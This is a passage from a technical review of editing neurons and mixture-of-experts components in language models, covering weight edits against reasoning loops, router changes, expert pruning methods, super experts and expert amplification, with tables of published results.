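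TabbyML also recorded the edited neurons' activity during runs. Inside loops, the push from the edit was 2 to 4 times as large as in the rest of the same run, because the neurons are more active there, and it opposed what the neurons were writing. When TabbyML ran the edited weights over text from the original model's loops, the neurons in layer 19 were about half as active. The share of next tokens in the loop that received a probability below 90% rose from 0.4% with the original model to 15.9% with the edited weights.

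That is enough to make long loops unlikely. If the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, a token with a probability below 90% leaves at least a 10% chance of writing something else. With about 16 such tokens in 100, the model has at most a 19% chance of staying in the loop for all 100. These recordings cover only four loops and one control run, and TabbyML describes the pattern as a correlation.

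### Disagreement about Astra's edit

Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as part of a new kind of programming, in which language models reason about weights and change them directly. ZhiW and three co-authors at UC San Diego replied that it is activation steering whose strength depends on the input. They improved on the edit by training a "sensing vector" to set that strength. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much more effective steering direction than the model's own outputs, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered a lot.

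honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, makes a related complaint. Some of the experiments by Takehi and colleagues did have Astra read raw weights without tools, but for the Qwen edit it wrote Python programs. Barry showed that most of Astra's search amounts to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Solving two of these took about a minute each, where Astra had needed about 8 hours, and changed only an eighth as many weights. Barry also found that a steering vector does the same job.

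Given the algebra, the critics are almost certainly right about the mechanism, but their objection concerns what to call the edit and how much credit Astra deserves, not the size of the improvement. Their point bears on inversion because it identifies where the direction came from. Astra compared text with and without looping, found a direction for the difference, and used the neurons mainly to apply it at the right moments. It did not pick neurons that seemed responsible for looping and reverse their outputs. If a steering vector works as well, the choice of neurons may not have mattered very much.

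### Why subtracting a difference works better

Both kinds of learned difference start from a comparison that isolates the behaviour. Inversion uses the neuron's existing vector, which may be only loosely related to the behaviour even if the neuron reliably fires during it. The strength of the subtraction is also adjustable, whereas inversion at m = −1 always changes the stream by twice the neuron's contribution. Contrastive weight steering gets the opposite behaviour from training examples, and the looping model only had to stop and could already finish an answer, so neither successful case depended on finding an opposite by chance.

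Inverting many neurons together could narrow the gap. The output vector in the last table has a component of 0.2 along v and 1.0 in an unrelated direction. Inverting one such neuron with an activation of 1 changes the stream by 0.4 along v and by 2.0 in the unrelated direction, so the unintended change is five times the intended one. If 64 such neurons are inverted and their unrelated directions are all at right angles to each other, the intended changes add up to 25.6, while the unintended changes have a combined length of only 2 × √64 = 16. Subtracting 0.5v from all 64 neurons instead gives an intended change of 32 and no unintended change.

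This calculation favours inversion because it assumes that all 64 neurons write towards v and that their other components are unrelated. If those components share a direction, such as one that promotes a reasoning style in general, they add up just as the intended changes do, and the combined unintended change could be as long as 128.

A learned difference could also help to choose neurons for inversion. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its original version to find those behind the trained behaviour. An experimenter could look among these for neurons whose output vectors lie almost entirely along the direction of the behaviour, since inversion and subtraction are nearly the same edit for them. Testing these neurons at m = 0, at m = −1, and with a multiple of v subtracted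 to make an equally large change would show whether inversion ever achieves anything that the other two edits cannot.

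## The same edits applied to whole experts

The four edits have the same mathematical form for whole experts as for neurons, but with experts one can also edit the router. Editing either the expert or the routing can reduce the expert's influence, but the two methods give different results.

### What the router adds

Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, and at one token the router gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The layer keeps the top two and divides their probabilities by their sum, 0.8, so it adds 0.625 times A's output and 0.375 times B's. The table shows what several edits to A do at this token.

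| Edit | Weight on A's original output | on B | on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.00 |
| zero A's weights | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| bar A from selection | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| halve A's output | 0.31 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.69 |
| double A's output | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0 | 1.63 |
| double A's router probability | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 | 1.00 |
| negate A's output | −0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |

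Zeroing A's weights makes its output zero, but the router still selects A because it reads the residual stream before the experts run. The layer therefore adds only B's output, weighted by 0.375. Barring A from selection makes the router select C instead and split the full weight between B and C. Negating A's output also leaves A selected, but the layer then subtracts A's original output instead of adding it.

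Doubling A's output doesn't affect B, but doubling A's router probability lowers B's weight and raises A's only from 0.625 to 0.77. Under this rule a router weight can't exceed 1, so a change made before normalisation can't amplify an expert beyond its full output.

Doubling the router's raw score, from which it computes the probability, is less predictable. Scores of 2.00, 1.49 and 1.08 give the probabilities in the example, and doubling the first raises A's weight to about 0.92. But scores of −1.00, −1.51 and −1.92 give the same probabilities, and doubling the first of these to −2.00 drops A to third place and out of the layer's output. Adding a constant to the score avoids this problem. For example, adding 0.69 always doubles A's odds against each other expert.

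Any multiplier on an expert's output can be saved in the model file as a static edit. So can a multiplier on the weight the router assigns to an expert, if it is applied after selection and normalisation, because it has the same effect. An editor can also bar an expert permanently by deleting it together with its row of router parameters, as pruning methods do. Most other changes to routing need extra code while the model runs, though a constant addition to an expert's score could be stored in the router's bias term if it has one.

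### Weighting the remaining experts

*Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to handle the weight of a disabled expert, tested by disabling the least active half of the experts in every layer of five models. Two of them, zeroing the experts' output and barring them from selection, are in the table above. The third leaves the slots empty but scales up the surviving experts' weights until they sum to one, so B would get a weight of 1. The fourth fills the slots but uses the original probabilities without dividing by their sum, so B would get 0.3 and C 0.2. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

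| Model | Unedited | Zeroed | Barred | Survivors scaled up | Raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10.9 | 799 | 233 | 16,073 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.0 | 17.2 | 45.2 | 258,622 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | 7.9 | 113 | 44.3 | 74.0 | 10,302 |
| Granite-3.1-1B | 9.2 | 256 | 73.3 | 187 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.0 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 112 |

The worst method depends on how the model was trained. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2 use raw probabilities in training, so the weights of their selected experts sum to less than one. Scaling the remaining experts' weights up to a sum of one amplifies every expert's output relative to the rest of the residual stream, in every layer. Granite and Qwen3 divide the weights by their sum in training, so using raw probabilities shrinks every expert's output instead. Cheng and colleagues used this arithmetic to predict the worst method for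 each model and were right in all five cases.

These results also happen to test the effect of scaling experts up and down together. Another run, on OLMoE, separates this effect from that of losing experts, because it kept every expert available. With 16 experts active per token instead of the usual 8, perplexity was 10.75, and normalising the weights raised it to 88.76. A multiplier that would do little when applied to a single expert can evidently do great damage when applied to all of them.

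Zeroing and barring both follow the training rule, and neither is always better. Barring did less damage to OLMoE and Granite, zeroing did less to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the two had nearly the same effect on Qwen3. Zeroing an expert removes part of the layer's output, while barring it adds the output of an expert that the router ranked lower for that token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 66.2% to at most 1.8% with either method, so a perplexity of 17 did not indicate a usable model.

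### Removing experts to save memory

Most research on removing experts aims to make models smaller. In Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters belong to experts, and all of them must stay in memory although each token uses only a few. *REAP the Experts*, by Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), scores an expert by the average size of its contribution over the tokens that select it:

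score = average of r × ‖E‖

where r is the router weight and E the expert's output. REAP, as the method is called, removes the experts with the lowest scores. At 50% removal, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 generated code almost as well as before. Lasby and colleagues also found that removing experts works better for generating text than merging several into one, because after a merger the router can no longer weight them separately.

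REAP scores each expert alone. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, add a term for each pair of experts that the router selects together:

Fᵢⱼ = average of rᵢ‖Eᵢ‖ × rⱼ‖Eⱼ‖

Their method, HOPE, looks for the set of experts with the smallest total of F, counting both the single terms Fᵢᵢ and the pairs. If two experts each have a single term of 1, the total for removing both is 2 when they never work together and 3 when Fᵢⱼ is 0.5, since the pair counts in both orders. Le Cun and colleagues left out these pair terms for single weights, but including them is feasible for experts because a layer has only a few hundred.

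Tseng and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of the experts from three models. HOPE had the best average rank of five methods (2.07), and its advantage grew as they removed more experts. At 40% to 50% removal, it beat REAP in every test of long coding tasks, by 2.8 points on average. But F uses only the lengths of the outputs, so none of its entries can be negative. As a result, F treats two experts that cancel each other out as if they reinforced each other.

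The highest removal rates also depend on adjusting the experts that remain. Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, express pruning as multiplying each expert's router score by 0 or 1, followed by the usual selection and normalisation. They removed 75% of the experts in Qwen3-235B-A22B and adjusted the weights of the rest to compensate, and the model kept 97% of its score on a mathematics test. However, they used mathematical text to choose which experts to keep, so the pruned model is specialised for mathematics, and the test doesn't measure what else it lost.

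### When perplexity misleads

Perplexity on ordinary text is the usual check for side effects, but it can fail badly when the edits are to experts. In *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) used several methods to remove a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The last two columns give accuracy on school mathematics and on a much harder mathematics competition.

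| Experts removed | Perplexity | School mathematics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 126.0 | 88.9% | 76.7% |
| random | 41.0 | 78.5% | 33.3% |
| lowest total router probability | 83.3 | 83.2% | 46.7% |
| lowest REAP score | 145.0 | 89.3% | 73.3% |
| chosen to protect the worst-hit subject | 107.1 | 92.9% | 63.3% |

Removing experts at random cut perplexity to a third and harmed mathematics performance the most. REAP raised perplexity and preserved mathematics performance, but cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 64.5% to 47.7%. In Mixtral-8x7B, by contrast, perplexity and accuracy got worse together.

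Kapusuzoglu and colleagues blame how gpt-oss learned to route. Training usually includes a penalty for using experts unevenly, and in gpt-oss this penalty was about 900 times as strong as in Mixtral. The router therefore spreads its probabilities almost evenly at each token, and averages over many texts hide which experts matter for which subject. This is plausible, but comparing two models can't establish it, since gpt-oss and Mixtral differ in many other ways. Even the unedited model has a very high perplexity, 126. Wikipedia text may be a poor test for a model tuned to write something different, in which case perplexity was uninformative even for the unedited model.

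### Super experts

A few experts are indispensable. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for extreme values in expert outputs to find these experts, which they then removed.

| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.2% → 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.3% → 43.9% |
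| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8% → 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.6% → 1.8% |

Removing the same number of random experts changed the average scores by less than 0.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 was tested on hard reasoning problems, which may be why it lost almost all of its performance while its perplexity rose only to 5.18. Here too, perplexity alone would have greatly understated the damage.

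Super experts resemble the super weights of ordinary models. On rare tokens, they add enormous values to the residual stream, starting in the first few layers, and these values persist through nearly all later layers. The values are needed to form attention sinks, which are tokens that receive an attention head's surplus attention. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, the sinks collapsed.

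The same experts stood out on every kind of text tested, both before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. One scan for extreme outputs should therefore be enough to identify which experts to leave unedited.

### Do routing statistics show which experts matter?

Pruning scores rest on the assumption that an expert's statistics on past text predict the damage from removing it. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this on single tokens. They used four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the size of its activations, how much that size varies, and its average router weight when selected. At a given token, they zeroed the active expert with the highest value of a statistic, then the one with the lowest, and compared the rise in loss. They did this at 200 tokens for each statistic in five layers of each of three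 models, giving 60 comparisons.

None of the four statistics reliably predicted which expert mattered more. The only clear signal was the router's weight at the tested token, and only in the last layer of OLMoE.

A further test on OLMoE suggests that redundancy is the reason. Zeroing seven of the eight active experts in a single early or middle layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, which is a rise in perplexity of under 9%. In the last layer, the same edit raised the loss by 0.431 and perplexity by 54%. Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning methods succeed because removing almost any experts from the earlier layers does little harm, rather than because the methods identify dispensable experts.

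The audit doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares only experts that are active at the same token and so ignores how often each one is active. If the damage per token is equal, removing an expert that runs on 20% of tokens does twenty times as much total damage as removing one that runs on 1%. The audit also changes one layer at a time, while pruning changes them all. The choice of experts clearly mattered when Cheng and colleagues zeroed half of them in every layer of Granite-3.1-3B, as it does for super experts. Zeroing the least active ones gave a perplexity of 113, while three random choices gave between 11,428 and 93,759.

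In the audit, an expert's general record was a poor guide to what it contributes at a particular token. This is a bigger problem for changing a behaviour than for shrinking a model, because a behaviour shows up at particular tokens.

### Blocking a single expert

The clearest evidence that one expert can control one kind of output comes from very small models. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models of about 80 million parameters with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. They labelled the experts by the words their output vectors promote, then barred one expert at a time from selection.

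| Expert barred | Change in probability of that category | Same number of random experts |
|---|---|---|
| time words ("before", "after") | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| place names | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| connectives ("moreover") | −0.4% | 0.0% |

Barring the time expert and 99 of its neighbours gave −33.4%, so the single expert accounted for the whole effect. The router seldom selected the last two experts on the test prompts, so editing them had no effect, even if their labels correctly described what they write.

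The random control is weaker than it looks. Each token uses about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a randomly chosen expert is almost certainly idle, and barring an idle expert changes nothing. Barring a different expert that was active on the same prompts would have been a much harder test.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also zeroed the weights of one heavily weighted expert, which cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9% for the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". In another test, they replaced the output vector of the place-name expert. This lowered the probability of place names by 45.8%, about twice the effect of barring, and had no effect on control prompts. The effect may be larger because another expert replaces a barred one and may do some of the same work, whereas a rewritten expert keeps its slot.

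Each expert in this model has one input vector and one output vector, which makes it a single neuron with its own router entry. The results are therefore better evidence about neurons than about the experts in large models, which contain hundreds of neurons each. Even among these tiny experts, only about 15% promoted words from one clear category.

### Amplifying experts

*Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RICE, a method that amplifies a couple of experts in DeepSeek-R1 to try to improve its reasoning. RICE favours experts that the router selects when the model writes the marker that opens its reasoning, and ranks them lower if they are also active at the closing marker or at the word "Alternatively". It then multiplies the chosen experts' router weights after the router has made its selection, without rescaling the others, so a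 static edit would have the same effect. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

| m | Two chosen experts | Five chosen experts | Two random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 80.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 128 | 83.3% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
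| 512 | 46.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |

The 10-point gain amounts to three of the 30 problems. At an accuracy near 73%, the standard error on 30 problems is about 8 points, so the jump from 70.0% to 83.3% and back to 73.3% as m goes from 2 to 8 looks like noise. The researchers also chose the experts and the multiplier using these same problems. On the 2025 competition, which they did not use for those choices, a multiplier of 64 raised DeepSeek-R1 from 63.3% to 73.3%, again a gain of three problems. Editing two experts in Qwen3-235B gained two problems on the 2025 test and none on the 2024 test. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the edits improve reasoning.

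The evidence that large multipliers cause harm is much stronger. With five experts amplified by a factor of 512, DeepSeek-R1 solved nothing and repeated meaningless tokens. Surprisingly, it tolerated a multiplier of 128 on two experts. The selection method favours experts that are active at the opening marker and seldom elsewhere, so the multiplier may have applied at very few tokens.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, changed the routing itself. They had noticed that models do better in a language when the middle layers route its text much as they route English. So they found experts that the router selects more often on English mathematics than on general English text, and raised those experts' router scores when the model solved problems in ten other languages. In most runs they added half a standard deviation of the layer's scores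 to each score, and in some they forced the router to select these experts.

| Model | Experts promoted | Mathematics in ten languages | Mathematics in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 95.2% → 94.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 88.0% → 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 89.6% → 89.2% |

Scores on medical questions in 13 languages rose by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The gains were small but appeared in every model and both subjects. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and task, which may account for part of the gains. Promoting experts slightly outside the middle layers made the models worse, and barring experts never helped.

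This edit is mainly meant to bring in experts that the router would otherwise pass over, for example on Swahili text. Multiplying the same experts' weights by m could not do this, because an expert that isn't selected contributes nothing at any value of m. Amplification can't switch on a silent neuron for the same reason, but an unselected expert is easier to switch on, because one addition to its router score is enough to activate the whole expert.

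### Is an expert a cleaner unit than a neuron?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, make the best case for editing whole experts. They tested how well a single neuron can detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of code. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers, and the gap was wider in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. They infer that an expert made of such neurons, and run only on related text, should have a coherent function. They used a language model to write a one-sentence label for each of several hundred experts, and a second check confirmed that most labels could be used to distinguish an expert's texts from those of its neighbours. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE, for example, closes brackets in mathematical typesetting.

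The neuron comparison favours experts somewhat. It takes the best neurons from any expert in any layer, which gives a mixture-of-experts model many more candidates. It also tests each neuron only on tokens that the router had already sent to the neuron's expert. To check that the labels describe real effects, Herbst and colleagues measured how much each of 30 experts added directly to the score of an expected word. They did not remove any expert, so they did not test whether the labels can guide editing.

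*SAE Interprets MoE*, by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives a better idea of an expert's breadth. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's output into many features, on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each feature's strength is the sum of contributions from the eight active experts, so they could calculate each expert's share. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of its strength on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Most features depended mainly on one or two experts, and most pairs of experts shared almost no features.

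Experts specialise in whole subfields. One covers Java and Android, another front-end web code, and another geography and weather. Based on the published shares, an expert in layer 30 is a main contributor to roughly 9,000 of the about one million features. Zeroing the Java expert would presumably weaken thousands of Java-related features, most of which the edit was not meant to remove.

Editing a single neuron is a narrower change than editing a whole expert if Cammarata's estimate is roughly right and most neurons have one main function for each sign. Experts are easier to test exhaustively because there are fewer of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, few enough to zero one at a time and measure every result, whereas testing every neuron would take hundreds of times as many runs. A sensible compromise is to find the relevant expert first and then edit only some of its neurons.

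The kind of specialisation also matters. Experts that specialise in subfields or formatting tasks are good targets for making a model forget a subject. Flattery and false claims can occur in any subject, so there is less reason to expect an expert to be responsible for them.

### Negating an expert

No published experiment seems to have negated a whole expert, so the case for or against it rests on reasoning from other results.

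Negation is even less likely to reverse the effect of an expert than that of a neuron. An opposite vector need not have the opposite meaning, and an expert writes a different vector for each input, so this would have to hold for many vectors. Experts in a layer may also do some of the same work. Suppose A and B in the first example both add the same background vector c, which later layers depend on. The unedited layer adds 1.0c. Zeroing A leaves 0.375c, but negating A gives −0.25c, so the background changes sign even though B is unedited. Barring A would leave the background intact if C also adds c.

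Experts also suppress some features. Zhuo and colleagues found that, of the eight experts active when a feature is on, between 1.3 and 2.1 on average make no positive contribution to it. If an expert's contribution is negative, inverting the sign of its output would strengthen that feature but weaken everything the expert normally supports. The full extent of this suppression is unknown, because a feature that an expert suppresses completely never appears in the data.

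The nearest thing to a negative expert is in Irureta, Imaz and colleagues (2026), in *DPMA*, a method for compressing models that can merge a removed expert into one that stays. With W for weights and b for a trained coefficient, the expert that stays becomes

W(new) = W(kept) + b × (W(removed) − W(kept))

A negative b is allowed, and b = −0.2 gives 1.2 times the kept expert minus 0.2 times the removed one. This moves the kept expert away from the removed one, much as subtracting a task vector moves a model away from a task, so it isn't a test of sign inversion either.
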